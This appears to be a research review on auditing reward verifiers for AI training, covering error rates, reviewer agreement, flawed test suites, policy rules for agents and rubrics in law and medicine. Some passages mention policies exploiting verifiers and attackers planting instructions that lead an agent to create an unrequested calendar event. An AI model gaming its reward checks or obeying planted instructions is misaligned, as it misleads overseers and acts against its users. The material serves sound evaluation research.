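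Cases like these are a strong reason to look at real runs. AssistantBench's verifier compares the agent's answer with a reference answer, and it could pass every test of that comparison while the search engine the agent needs is down. Replaying a known solution on the live web would reveal the problem, but that would test the whole task and not just the verifier.

The figures for single benchmarks are rough. Five wrong verdicts in 23 are compatible with a true share of about 10 to 42 percent, and zero in 24 is compatible with a share of up to about 14 percent. The overall 15.3 percent is the share of rejections that were wrong. Calculating a false-negative rate would also require knowing how many correct runs the scripts accepted. Dong and colleagues sampled only runs the scripts had marked as failures, so they could not have found false positives like those Abrich produced in WorkArena by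 filling in an extra field.

The measured error rate also depends on who reviews the verdicts. On the 104 runs that everyone labelled, one group of people judged 20.2 percent of the verdicts wrong and the other 13.5 percent. The two models judged 13.5 and 7.7 percent wrong. Agreement between the two groups of people was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.59, though the team had deliberately filled this set with difficult cases. The published 95 percent interval for the overall result, 10.4 to 22.0 percent, accounts only for sampling error, and different reviewers could move the estimate by several more points.

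The evidence that reviewers receive could also affect how many false negatives they find. Without screenshots, one model found 8 false negatives instead of 14, and the other found 6 instead of 10. The team didn't repeat this test with people, but someone working from a text log alone would probably miss successes too.

### Whose errors are the 8 in 30?

An older and larger audit, *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), also covers runs that the verifiers accepted. Six experts labeled 1,302 runs by four models. Newer models have long since overtaken all four. The tasks came from the web benchmarks in the table above and from WorkArena++, a harder version of WorkArena.

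The benchmarks' rule-based verifiers rejected 44 percent of the runs that the experts considered successful (a recall of 55.9 percent), and about one in six of the runs they accepted had failed in the experts' view (a precision of 83.8 percent). For example, one WebArena task was to name the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The verifier required the exact text "Acadia National Park", so it rejected an answer that named the park in a full sentence.

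The errors also changed the ranking of the models. On WebArena, the rules gave Qwen2.5-VL a success rate of 29.5 percent and GPT-4o 25.6 percent, while the experts gave them 33.3 and 42.3 percent. A verifier that rejected the same share of every model's successes, and made no other errors, would lower the scores without changing their order. These verifiers underrated some models more than others, perhaps because the models phrase their answers differently. If so, training with such a verifier would reward particular phrasing as well as correctness.

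In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) later asked one expert to recheck 30 of these runs, all of which Lù and colleagues' experts had labelled successful. The new expert disagreed with 8 of the labels, which the paper reports as 8 false positives and a false-positive rate of about 27 percent. These are disputed human judgments, not errors by a verifier, and the 27 percent is the share of "successful" labels that the new expert rejected, which isn't a false-positive rate.

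In one of the eight disagreements, the task was to open the item whose picture showed a desktop screenshot, and the agent opened one showing a phone screenshot. That looks like an oversight by the original experts. Some of the other disagreements may come from different definitions. Lù and colleagues recorded unwanted side effects separately from success, while Rosset and colleagues count a run as a failure if, for example, the agent bought a warranty that nobody requested. When two experts disagree, the disagreement doesn't establish which of them is right. With only 30 runs, the 95 percent interval is also wide, from 14 to 44 percent.

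The recheck matters for the claim that rules understate success. The last column of this table shows what the WebArena results would be if, for every model, 8 in 30 of the experts' success judgments were wrong.

| Model | Success by the rules | Success by the experts | Experts' rate, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 30.8% | 55.1% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 25.6% | 42.3% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 29.5% | 33.3% | 24.4% |
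| Llama 3.3 | 18.4% | 22.4% | 16.4% |

The rules would still score the two better models too low, but they would score the other two slightly too high. GPT-4o would still rank above Qwen2.5-VL. The correction is crude, since the experts' error rate may have varied by model. Even so, the changed ranking seems a safer finding than the claim that rules understate every model's success.

### Single reviewers and visible verdicts

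Zouak and colleagues acknowledge that one author did all the judging, so they have no measure of agreement between judges. Even a well-intentioned author may also want the verifier to do well. Lù and colleagues had a second expert label GPT-4o's runs on WebArena, and the two experts agreed on success in 89.3 percent of cases. That is good agreement for web tasks, but they still differed on about one run in nine. Experts have less room to disagree about a mathematical counterexample than about a shopping task. Where experts differ on a tenth of the outputs, a single reviewer can't establish that a verifier is wrong only 2 percent of the time.

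Showing reviewers the verdict first causes a different problem, which Rosset and colleagues measured. They had built the Universal Verifier, a model judge that writes a list of criteria for each task and checks them against screenshots. At least two reviewers from an outside company judged each of 106 runs of a small web agent without seeing the verdict. They then saw the verdict and the verifier's reasons, and could change their minds.

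After seeing the verifier's verdicts, the reviewers changed 34 of their judgments about success, or 16.6 percent. Of these changes, 33 brought them into agreement with the verifier, including 31 that turned a success into a failure. The kappa between the verifier and the reviewers rose from 0.39 to 0.63, and the share of human-labelled successes that the verifier rejected fell from 62 to 35 percent. The same verifier therefore looks much better on the same runs if the reviewers have seen its verdicts.

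Many of the changes were probably corrections. One task asked for the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The agent had set the right filters, and one reviewer was inclined to trust the result until the verifier pointed to a cheaper car in the list. The same reviewer had accepted a list of services at a parcel shop because they sounded plausible, although no screenshot showed them. In other cases, reviewers may have deferred to a confident explanation. The study can't separate the two because it didn't test whether reviewers would accept a wrong verdict supported by persuasive reasons.

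This affects one of the paper's main claims, that the Universal Verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. The claim holds with labels from reviewers who had seen the verifier's verdict. In the paper's main comparison, which uses those labels, kappa is 0.58 between the verifier and reviewers and 0.53 between reviewers. With the blind labels, the figures are 0.39 and 0.57. The paper's comparison with two older verifiers on these runs also uses the labels made after reviewers saw the verdict, which favours the Universal Verifier because the reviewers had read its reasons. The Universal Verifier also did best on 140 runs labelled by in-house experts, but the team had used those runs while developing it.

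Blind judgments give the fairer estimate of the verifier's error rate, but showing experts the verdict afterward can still help them catch their own oversights. Rosset and colleagues publish both sets of results, so readers can see the difference.

### What a small sample can show

Even an expert who never errs can judge only the outputs in the sample, so the estimated share of wrong acceptances is uncertain. In the counterexample audit, 2 of the 101 accepted proposals were wrong, or 2.0 percent. Wilson's method, which suits small counts, gives a 95 percent interval of about 0.5 to 6.9 percent. The sample is far too small to estimate the share for a single area of mathematics. It contains eight accepted proposals from real analysis, and even if all eight were right, the true share of wrong acceptances there could be as high as 32 percent.

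A related calculation gives the chance of seeing a particular error at all. If the error is present in a share p of outputs, the chance that a random sample of n outputs contains at least one example is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If an error occurs in 1 percent of outputs, the chance of seeing it at least once in a sample of 177 is 1 − 0.99^177, or about 83 percent. If it occurs in 0.01 percent of outputs, the chance is 1 − 0.9999^177, or about 1.8 percent. For an error that occurs in a fraction p of outputs, a 95 percent chance of seeing it requires roughly 3/p outputs, which is about 300 for the first error and 30,000 for the second.

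False positives can appear only among the accepted outputs, so for them n is 101. A type of false positive that makes up 1 percent of acceptances has only a 64 percent chance of appearing in a sample that size. Zouak and colleagues report finding no evidence that the policy exploited the verifier. Their sample is good evidence against common exploits, since one behind 5 percent of acceptances would have had about a 99 percent chance of appearing, but it provides almost no evidence about rare ones.

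Rare errors can still matter, because training involves far more outputs than an audit does. In this study, the policy went through 3,506 problems four times and gave four answers to each problem every time, for a total of about 56,000 answers per run. An error present in 0.01 percent of them would appear five or six times on average, and there would be less than a 0.5 percent chance that it never appeared. If the verifier rewarded those answers, training could make them more common.

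The formula also gives only the chance that the sample contains the error. The expert still has to recognise it, which is harder when a policy has learned to make wrong answers look right.

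## What each method added when both were used on one verifier

Researchers rarely use both methods on the same verifier, but a few studies come close to a direct comparison. In each, a second check exposed errors that the first had missed, though the second check wasn't always strictly an expert audit.

### Constructed cases and human reviewers for scientific software

The verifier in *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* covers 3,000 tasks. In each, a model sees some of an existing program's inputs and outputs, but not its code, and must write a program that imitates it. The verifier runs the new program on inputs the model hasn't seen, about three per task, and compares the results with the original program's. Whole numbers and categories must match exactly, while other numbers may usually differ by up to one part in 10,000. Sixty tasks that produce 3D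 shapes use a separate comparison.

The team first tried outputs with obvious changes, and the verifier handled them well. They warn that easy cases like these can overstate reliability, so they built 35,873 harder ones. In some, they moved one number to just inside or just outside the tolerance. In others, they submitted the right output for the wrong input, or the output of a program that ignored one of its inputs. They used the results to adjust the tolerances for audio and map data and to add checks on 3D shapes. After these changes, the verifier made no errors on the 35,873 cases.

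That perfect score is weak evidence of how the verifier would do on new cases, because the team had tuned it on the same set. Also, about 45 percent of the cases were labeled using the verifier's own tolerance. A change of 0.99 times the tolerance counted as correct, and a change of 1.01 times the tolerance counted as wrong. Such cases can reveal an implementation error, but they can't show whether one part in 10,000 is the right tolerance for a seismic recording.

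The team then froze the verifier and built 1,200 new cases from 100 tasks. The verifier's result differed from the preset label in nine cases.

| Type of case | Cases | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, other data | 376 | 0 |
| Correct, 3D shapes | 24 | 6 |
| Wrong, other data | 752 | 2 |
| Wrong, 3D shapes | 48 | 1 |

Overall agreement was 99.25 percent, but the verifier rejected six of the 24 correct 3D shapes. All six described the right surface but divided it into different triangles. The correct shapes in the earlier set included reordered triangles and shifted objects, but apparently no surfaces divided in a new way. The six shapes failed a check on how well two surfaces cover each other. The team had strengthened that part of the comparison after the first round, so the repair may have caused the false negatives. The 25 percent rejection rate is a rough figure because the 24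 shapes seem to come from only six tasks.

Finally, two people reviewed 200 of the new cases blind, one labeled correct and one labeled wrong from each task. They agreed on 96 percent. After settling their differences, they rejected four of the preset labels and four of the verifier's verdicts, two in each direction.

All 200 cases were constructed rather than produced by a model attempting a task, so this review was not an expert audit in the sense used here. It shows how well the labels and the verifier match human judgment on planted changes, but not how often the verifier is wrong about the programs that models write.

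Even so, the reviewers probably found errors that the labels had hidden. On the 92 ordinary tasks, the reviewers disagreed with the verifier three times and with the labels twice. On the eight high-risk tasks, which the team reported separately, they disagreed with the verifier once and with the labels twice. If the reviewers disagreed with both on the same case, the label and the verifier must have agreed with each other, because there are only two possible verdicts. A comparison with the preset labels alone would then have scored the verifier's error as correct. The counts allow at most three such cases among the verifier's four errors. Three is the most likely number, because any fewer would mean more disagreements between the labels and the verifier than one would expect in 200 cases.

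Nobody audited the programs that models submitted, although Qwen3.8-Max alone passed 685 tasks in its first round. In a separate comparison of eight models, GPT-5.6 Sol passed a task about listing the software in a container by submitting a fallback, without fully working out a formula in the original program. The fallback may work for every valid input, or only for the few that the verifier tried. An expert who read the submitted program could probably tell which, but more cases built by changing the original program's outputs would not help.

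### An audit of the stricter tests

Adding tests is a common way to improve a verifier for code. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* shows why the larger suite's verdicts also need checking. The study uses MBPP, a collection of short Python problems with about three tests each, and MBPP+, which adds roughly 105 automatically generated tests per problem. The author trained a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, on 250 problems with the original MBPP tests as the verifier. During training, 2,821 outputs earned a reward but failed the MBPP+ tests.

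The author audited all 2,821 cases and confirmed only 1,342, or 47.6 percent, as wrong. Most of the others failed because of something in the stricter tests. Treating MBPP+ as always right would have counted every case as a false positive.

Sometimes the expected answer was wrong. MBPP+ gets its expected answers by running a reference solution. For a problem that asks for the longest run of capital letters, that solution has a bug and returns 0 instead of 1 for "Aaa". As a result, 48 of the problem's 102 extra tests require a wrong answer, so every correct program fails.

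Other tests used inputs that the problem doesn't allow. One problem accepts only whole numbers, but three of its tests supply values such as 1000000.0, which crash many otherwise correct programs. The author attributed all 97 rejections on this problem to the tests.

The reference solution can also follow a rule that isn't in the problem statement. In one problem, the task is to remove names that start with a lowercase letter. The reference solution also removes names with a capital after the first letter, such as McDonald, so programs that follow the instructions fail 38 of 111 tests. In another, the task is to check whether the brackets in an expression balance, and one test uses an empty expression, which the instructions don't cover. Of the 81 outputs rejected on that problem, 60 failed only this test. The remaining reason was speed, as some correct programs were too slow for the larger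 inputs.

Generating more tests from the same reference solutions would repeat most of these mistakes. Someone had to compare the expected answers with the instructions, and the rejected outputs showed which answers to check.

The author labels the 47.6 percent figure exploratory. Its 95 percent interval is wide, from 36.4 to 60.5 percent, because the outputs cluster on certain problems. Two smaller hand audits had failed. In the first, 8 of 24 verdicts depended on oddities in the tests. In the second, evidence overturned 6 of 20 labels that said a program was wrong. The author then audited the whole set, and the share of confirmed errors fell from 68.8 to 59.9 and then to 47.6 percent as more faults in the tests emerged.

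The author trusts the last figure most because each revision could only lower it. That protects against calling too many programs wrong, but the revisions may still have excused too many. Language models did much of the analysis, and one person made all the final rulings, as in the audit of the counterexamples.

When every problem counts equally, the share of confirmed errors is 80.8 percent. This figure, from the paper's own results, contradicts the author's claim that different ways of calculating the share all fall within two points of each other. So on a typical problem, most of the stricter tests' rejections were correct. The overall figure is lower because of a small number of problems with bad tests and many outputs, and a developer can start with those.

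The audit covered only outputs that the original tests accepted and the extra tests rejected, so it missed wrong programs that passed both sets and correct programs that failed the original tests. The extra tests, though the larger set, don't contain all the original ones. When the author trained models on the extra tests alone, 987 of 70,431 rewarded outputs (1.4 percent) failed the original tests. A developer who replaces an old suite with a larger one can therefore lose some useful checks.

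Real outputs were also useful before training. The author drew 16 solutions per problem from the untrained model and ran both sets of tests on them. The share of accepted solutions that failed the extra tests predicted which problems would have disputed rewards during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80 (1 would mean an identical ordering). Outputs from training later exposed disagreements on 74 problems that had shown none in this first sample. Both steps can be done without an expert, but they can't establish which set of tests is wrong.

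The disputed rewards did little measurable harm in this experiment. Training on the original tests produced 8.4 points more reward than training on the extra ones, but the resulting models differed by only 0.2 points on new problems. The models were small and the training was short, so larger runs could give different results.

### Real runs replayed through policy rules

*Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026) trains agents with a verifier that checks whether each action complies with a security policy. The tasks come from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does banking, travel and office work while attackers hide instructions in the data it reads. Yu wrote a one-page policy for each setting. A compiler that uses a language model turned the policies into executable rules and ran automatic checks to repair or discard defective ones.

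Those checks still missed some bad rules. Yu found them by replaying the untrained model's runs through the rules and looking for actions that the rules refused even though the user's task required them. Three rules refused legitimate actions on five tasks.

- In the travel setting, a user asked the agent to "add an event" to a calendar. The rule looked for one of twelve request words or phrases, such as "schedule" or "change", and "add" was not among them.
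- In banking, a user asked the agent to pay a bill. The account number was in the bill, but the rule allowed payments only to recipients whom the user had named or who already appeared in the account history.
- In the office setting, users asked for calendar events and a shared file on three tasks without spelling out every title, participant or file identifier. The rule required the user to have named them.

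The code did what the compiled rules specified in all three cases, so a test suite written from those rules would have passed. The compiled travel rule is looser than Yu's policy, which requires the user to have asked for the event, because it checks only whether the user asked for some change. The compiler also broadened the office rule. A suite written from the original policies might have caught the travel error if its author had thought of the word "add". The banking refusal is the clearest specification error, since the fault seems to lie in the rule itself.

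Among 570 successful training runs, 71 contained an action that the rules would reject. In 26 of those runs, the user had requested that action, so more than a third of the apparent violations were false negatives by the verifier.

Yu trained with the rules unchanged, so none of the 26 runs was used as a good example. The banking runs among them included the only successful uses of the payment tool, so the training data contained no approved payments. After training, the agent made 2.2 permitted payments per 100 runs on new banking tasks, down from 24.4. The bad rule explains only part of the drop, because attackers had requested some of the lost payments and the agent also became more cautious with other tools.

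Replaying runs this way can't reveal false positives, because it only detects refusals. The travel rule also had false positives. In a later evaluation, an attacker got an agent to create a calendar event, and the rule allowed it because the user had asked for some other change. A constructed case in which the user requests one change and the agent makes a different one could easily expose this.

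The replay also involved no expert, because legitimate actions were identified from the benchmark's own record of what each task requires. The check therefore takes little effort, but an error in the benchmark could lead a developer to loosen a correct rule.

### Rejected rewrites and rejected outputs

Both methods have produced figures for mathematics checkers, though in different studies. In Xin's suite, the four checkers failed to accept between 4.8 and 46.2 percent of the correct rewrites within their scope. Gupta and Joshi report that a study called TinyV audited 226,000 real responses and found that 38.5 percent of those a checker had rejected were correct. Differences in language, formatting and notation caused most of the mistakes.

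It is tempting to conclude that the checker in TinyV did about as badly as the worst ones in Xin's suite. But Xin's percentages are shares of correct answers, while 38.5 percent is a share of rejected answers, so the false-negative rate depends on how many answers the checker accepted. Suppose it rejected a share R of all answers and every answer it accepted was right, which is close to what Huang and colleagues found for similar checkers. The false-negative rate is then

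0.385R / (0.385R + 1 − R).

| Share of all answers rejected | False-negative rate |
|---|---|
| 20% | 8.8% |
| 50% | 27.8% |
| 80% | 60.6% |

The same audit result could therefore come from a fairly good checker or a terrible one. Gupta and Joshi also cite a study of MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, in which a rule-based checker had a false-negative rate of 10.4 percent. That figure is a better comparison because it has the same denominator as Xin's.

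Even if the denominators matched, the two methods would measure different things, because a policy's outputs have patterns that Xin's mix of rewrites doesn't reflect. If a policy ends every answer with a full stop, a small fault in how the verifier parses full stops could affect most of its rewards.

A developer could combine the two kinds of data by counting how often the policy uses each notation, then weighting the rejection rates from a suite like Xin's by those counts. This would estimate the checker's false-negative rate for that policy and show which repair would help most. The developer would still need an audit to cover notations that the suite leaves out.

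The TinyV results also suggest that the verifier's mistakes affect learning. Gupta and Joshi report that repairing the false negatives raised the trained model's final score from 51.82 to 54.46. Rejection rates on rewrites can't provide this evidence by themselves.

### Turning audit findings into tests

Once an audit finds an error, a developer can turn it into a regression test, a case to rerun after every change to the verifier. The developer saves the task, the output, the expert's verdict and the reason for it, then repairs the verifier and confirms that it now gives the right verdict.

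A bad repair can easily pass a single saved case, so the case needs related ones. Zouak and colleagues' verifier rejected a valid counterexample because of the name "Matrix". A developer saving that case should add other answers that use the name, including both valid ones and invalid ones that the verifier must still reject. Otherwise, a repair that accepts anything containing "Matrix" would pass.

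*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* did something similar on a larger scale. It turned the audit's rulings into written rules for each problem and later applied them to outputs from new, longer training runs with two other models. For one model, 24 problems had no ruling from the original audit, but they produced only 3.8 percent of the disputed outputs. For the other, 13 such problems produced 1.3 percent. The original rulings therefore covered nearly all the later disputed outputs, largely because the training problems were the same. Far fewer of the rulings would apply to new problems.

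A permanent test made from an expert's verdict keeps any mistake in that verdict. If the author had made permanent tests from the 20 programs labelled "wrong" in the second manual audit, at least six of those tests would have required the verifier to reject a program without good grounds. Recording the expert's reasons with each test makes it easier to recheck doubtful ones.

New checks need to be tested before any audit. *Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes how the data company Scale AI does this for office tasks. Experts write a list of criteria, and the team writes automatic checks for the ones a program can decide. Before using a new check, the team runs it on a file with a deliberate defect and confirms that the score falls.

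Their reason is an experiment with 603 verifiers that coding models had written. All 603 gave full marks to the reference answer. The team then changed the most important number in the document for 38 tasks, and none of the 38 verifiers failed the altered document. Twenty-five still gave full marks. The other 13 marked the relevant item as wrong, but averaged it with so many other items that the total score fell by only 0.4 to 10.7 percent. Shi and colleagues recommend failing the whole document when its most important number is wrong. The 13 cases also show why a developer should test the final reward as well as the individual checks.

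In another case, testing a model judge on a financial memo known to be correct exposed a fault. The judge gave the memo only half marks because the software that prepared its input had extracted the text but left out the charts. Adding images of the charts raised the score to 0.98 and helped the judge catch a real mistake by a model, which had drawn a loss as a gain.

This is a company's account of its own methods, with little detail on how it chose the 38 tasks, so the result may not hold for all 603 verifiers. The experts also contributed before there were any outputs to judge. Developers can use a defective file to show that a check misses an error. To find out whether the check also rejects good documents with unexpected layouts, they need varied correct documents, and real outputs are a good source of them.

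### The missing comparison

None of these studies ran both methods at equal cost on one verifier with planted errors of known kinds, so it is hard to say whether a developer with 40 hours of expert time should spend them writing test cases or judging outputs.

To compare the two methods directly, researchers could plant implementation errors, specification errors and broken tasks in a working verifier. One team would write a test suite and another would audit real outputs, with the same budget and no knowledge of the faults. The researchers would count how many faults of each kind each team found, and how often each team reported a fault that wasn't there. Some of the outputs should come from a policy trained on the faulty verifier, because an untrained model might never trigger the errors that matter most.

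The choice of faults could decide the result. A missing check for full stops would favour the test writers, and a reference answer that contradicts the instructions would favour the auditors. The researchers would therefore do best to copy faults from real verifiers, in roughly the proportions that occur there. Those proportions are uncertain, since estimates of them depend on which method people used to look for the faults.

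## Domain-specific biases in the verifier, the rules and the experts

A domain-specific bias is a systematic error that comes from a field's notation, conventions, language or standards of practice. For example, an accountant reads "(1,200)" as a loss of 1,200, but a checker written for mathematics may read it as a pair of numbers. The bias can affect the verifier, the rules a developer uses to test it, or the experts who judge its verdicts. If all three come from the same field or country, they can agree and still be wrong.

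### Verifier accuracy by field

The clearest evidence comes from mathematics checkers used outside mathematics. Huang and colleagues ran their three checkers on a single policy's answers to questions from four mathematics datasets and from WebInstruct-Verified, a broader collection that includes physics and finance. The table shows each checker's recall.

| Checker | Mathematics, average of four datasets | Broader collection |
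|---|---|---|
| Verl | 0.86 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Math-Verify | 0.93 | 0.47 |

The checkers rejected 7 to 14 percent of the correct answers in mathematics, but 42 to 65 percent in the broader collection. Precision stayed at 98 percent or higher, so a developer who looked only for wrong acceptances would have missed these errors. Math-Verify was slightly ahead in mathematics, but Qwen-Math was clearly better on the broader collection.

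Rules also appear to perform poorly in a later study, *StudyBench* (2026), which ran them on 6,720 answers by Qwen3-8B and passed the ones they rejected to a language model. The rules accepted 739 answers and the language model accepted another 1,753. If the language model was right, the rules' recall was 739/2,492, or 29.65 percent. Even if half of its acceptances were mistakes, their recall would rise only to about 46 percent. The reported precision of 1 is an assumption, since the language model never saw the 739 answers the rules accepted. Only the rules set the reward in training, so a policy probably gets no reward for most of its correct answers.

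*General-Reasoner* (2025) reports an even lower figure for its rule-based checker, which is based on Math-Verify. The checker accepted only 22.2 percent of 50,000 answers that Gemini-2.0-Flash had judged correct, whereas Math-Verify had a recall of 47 percent in Huang and colleagues' broader collection. The two studies used different answers, different judges of correctness and perhaps different Math-Verify settings, so neither figure is a general measure of the checker's recall.

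These checkers do badly because they were written to compare mathematical expressions. Answers in other fields often include units, lists or sentences, which can be written correctly in many ways. In *General-Reasoner*, false negatives were most common for lists and text. Multiple-choice questions also caused errors when the policy wrote out an option instead of giving its letter. A verifier model trained by the same team accepted 78.7 percent of the answers. It helped most in physics and engineering and less in economics, where more of the questions are multiple choice. Some of the difference between fields therefore comes from answer format.

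The same bias exists within mathematics. *TinyV* (2025), the audit of rejected answers mentioned earlier, found that differences in language were the largest cause of false negatives, mainly when the reference or the model's answer contained ordinary words. The rate of false negatives was highest, at over 50 percent, for CN_K12, a collection of Chinese school problems. Even pure notation can depend on context. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, the checker rejected the policy's answer of 45° for an angle because the reference was π/4.

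Low recall may also make training less effective. Huang and colleagues trained one model on the broader collection with Math-Verify alone, and another with a verifier model rechecking the answers that Math-Verify rejected. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, the first model scored 41.4 percent and the second 45.0 percent. A difference of seven questions is weak evidence by itself, but the model trained with the second check also did better in a similar comparison in mathematics.

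Other verifiers have different biases. Gupta and Joshi conclude that unit tests mostly err by accepting wrong programs, and that model judges also tend to accept too much. In formal mathematics, a program called the Lean kernel can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement matches the original problem. One audit of five formal mathematics benchmarks reported 4,833 findings, including statements too empty to test anything and others that nobody could prove. A developer who moves from mathematics to another field therefore can't assume that false negatives will still be the main problem.

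### A suite that shares the verifier's assumptions

Half of the faulty verifiers that Yin and colleagues examined came with tests based on the same mistaken assumptions. Tests can also miss a field's conventions in this way, since a programmer who never thought about units will leave them out of both the verifier and its tests.

The problem is harder to see when the rules concern professional practice. *LexRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides 649 questions on Chinese law with 12,337 criteria written by legal experts. Each question has its own rubric, a list of criteria with points for meeting them.

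In one question, three people have claims on the same car. B registered a mortgage on it, C later received it as a pledge (security for a debt), and D repaired it and kept it because nobody paid the bill. Under China's Civil Code, D's right to keep the car (a lien) ranks first, followed by B's mortgage and C's pledge. The rubric gives 8 points for putting the lien first, 8 for ranking B above C and 10 for stating the full order. An answer loses points if it puts the lien below the mortgage or the pledge.

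Suppose a developer uses this rubric for a country where a registered mortgage outranks a later repairer's lien. The correct order there is B, D, C.

| Order in the answer | Points from these criteria | Under Chinese law | In the other country |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, B, C | 26 | Correct | Wrong |
| B, D, C | 8, minus the penalty | Wrong | Correct |

A test suite written from the rubric would contain rephrased versions of the first answer, which should pass, and answers in the wrong order, which should fail. The verifier could pass every test, and experts in Chinese law would confirm every verdict. But in the other country, the verifier would reward the wrong answer and reject the right one. If the policy gave only these two answers, both error rates would be 100 percent and J would be −1, so training would make the correct answer less likely.

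Chen and colleagues state that their benchmark covers only Chinese law. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) likewise warn that *ClinConsensus*, a set of 2,500 medical cases based on Chinese practice, would need to be validated again for use in other health systems. The risk comes from reusing such rubrics elsewhere without revalidating them.

One precaution is to name the country in the task. For *PRBench*, a benchmark of 1,100 law and finance tasks, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) encouraged the experts who wrote the questions to hint at the relevant jurisdiction. But the tasks cover 114 countries and dependencies, and an average of fewer than ten tasks each is too few to show how well a verifier works in most of them.

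### How far experts agree

The formula for Cohen's kappa, the chance-corrected measure of agreement in several of the audits above, is

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Here p is the share of cases on which the judges agree, and c is the share on which they would agree if each kept the same totals of yes and no verdicts but assigned them at random. Chen and colleagues compared a model judge, Qwen3.6-27B, with three legal experts. On average, the model agreed with an expert on 79.36 percent of the criteria, and kappa was 0.589. These figures give a c of about 0.50, so the model and the experts achieved about 59 percent of the possible improvement over chance agreement.

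Kappa also depends on how common each verdict is. Suppose two experts agree on 90 percent of outputs. If each accepts half of them, c is 0.5 and kappa is 0.80. If each accepts 90 percent, c is 0.82 and kappa is 0.44. A lower kappa in one field doesn't necessarily mean its experts disagree more often.

| Study | Field | Who is compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akyürek and colleagues | Law and finance | Two experts | κ = 0.589 |
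| Akyürek and colleagues | Law and finance | GPT-4.1 and experts | κ = 0.605 |
| Akyürek and colleagues | Law and finance | Claude Haiku 4.5 and experts | κ = 0.535 |
| Chen and colleagues | Chinese law | Qwen3.6-27B and experts | κ = 0.589 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Medicine in China | Two groups of physicians | Macro-F1 = 0.772 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Medicine in China | GPT-5.1 and physicians | Macro-F1 = 0.759 |

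Both studies report 0.589 by coincidence, but the figure measures something different in each. In Akyürek and colleagues' study, it is the agreement between two experts on 101 tasks, and GPT-4.1 agrees with the experts about as well as they agree with each other. In Chen and colleagues' study, it is the agreement between a model and experts. Without a figure for agreement among those experts, it is hard to say whether 0.589 is good for that task.

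Zheng and colleagues have by far the most data, with 82,500 matched decisions from each of two groups of physicians. They measure agreement with macro-F1, which combines precision and recall into one score for "met" and another for "not met", then averages the two. It doesn't correct for chance. The groups marked 51.0 and 54.3 percent of the criteria as met, so a macro-F1 of 0.772 corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.54.

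Agreement between the physicians ranged from 0.706 on answers by Kimi K2.5 to 0.837 on answers by DeepSeek V3.2. Zheng and colleagues attribute this variation to answers that sound plausible but leave important points implicit, such as when to seek emergency care. This may be right, but the differences could also partly reflect who did the grading. For the four models with the highest agreement, the second group had between 21 and 31 annotators per model, compared with 4 to 12 for the other seven.

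### When the standard itself is disputed

If experts disagree, even a perfect verifier can't agree with all of them. Suppose half of the outputs are correct and each expert independently misjudges a share e of both the correct and the incorrect ones. The kappa between two experts is then (1 − 2e)², and the kappa between an expert and a perfect verifier is its square root, 1 − 2e. If two experts have a kappa of 0.589, a perfect verifier would reach only about 0.77 with either of them. Each expert would be wrong about 12 percent of the time, and GPT-4.1, whose kappa with the experts is 0.605, would be wrong about 11 percent of the time.

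These estimates depend heavily on the errors being independent. If two experts learned the same mistaken rule, they will agree whenever it applies, and the calculation will count their shared error as accuracy. Adding more experts with the same training doesn't solve this. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and models grade legal answers, describes a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays. The reliability was 0.58 for one professor's grades but 0.96 for the average of all 17. Another 17 similar professors would have produced almost the same averages, but those averages would still include any bias common to American law professors.

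Model judges share errors too. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges together provided about as much independent evidence as two. A judge trained on expert labels may also copy the experts' habits. Zheng and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on physicians' decisions. It scored 0.844 against one group of physicians and 0.808 against the other, higher than the 0.772 the two groups scored against each other. The test used answers from new models, but apparently to the same 250 cases as the training data. The judge may therefore have learned how these physicians read these criteria, including any mistakes they shared.

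Some disagreements aren't errors. In a study of the Thai bar exam that Nagl reviews, three examiners agreed much better where the grading rules were explicit (0.75 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa) than overall (0.36). On a point the rules didn't cover, 22 of 26 model judges gave scores that matched or came close to the majority's reading. None reproduced the minority's reading, which was also defensible. A policy trained with such judges would learn to satisfy the majority, and the judges' agreement with the panel would look like accuracy.

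Medicine has the same difficulty. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, cite research on second opinions in which researchers could not always tell which of two doctors had been more accurate. They also caution that a medical team's consensus doesn't guarantee a correct decision.

### Wrong application and wrong rubrics

A verifier that grades with a rubric makes an implementation error when it misapplies a good rubric, and a specification error when it correctly applies a bad one. If the rubric for the car question awards 8 points for saying that the lien comes before the mortgage, a judge who overlooks that statement in an answer has made an implementation error. A judge who finds it and awards the 8 points in a country where the mortgage comes first has made a specification error.

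The agreement figures in the table above measure only the first kind of error, because the experts and the models both judged whether an answer met the written criteria. Two judges who applied the criteria perfectly would have a kappa of 1 even if every criterion were wrong for the country in question.

Rubrics can also be wrong within the country they were written for. Nagl gives the example of an exam that awards 4 points for question A and 6 for step B, which arises only if the answer to A is yes. A candidate who makes a defensible case for no never reaches step B and can get at most 4 of the 10 points. German examination law forbids marking a defensible solution as wrong, so a grader who follows this rubric exactly could grade unlawfully.

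One result from Zheng and colleagues raises doubts about what their medical rubrics measure. Physicians at leading hospitals answered 285 of the cases, and other physicians graded the answers. On average, the answers met 10.2 of the 30 criteria, or 34 percent. The 11 models tested on the full benchmark met between 39.6 and 52.1 percent, even though their grader, GPT-5.1, was stricter than the physicians. Perhaps doctors write short answers and leave out what seems obvious to them, but the criteria may also go beyond what good practice requires. The team used the result to set a threshold of 10 criteria, which helps with scoring but doesn't show which explanation is right.

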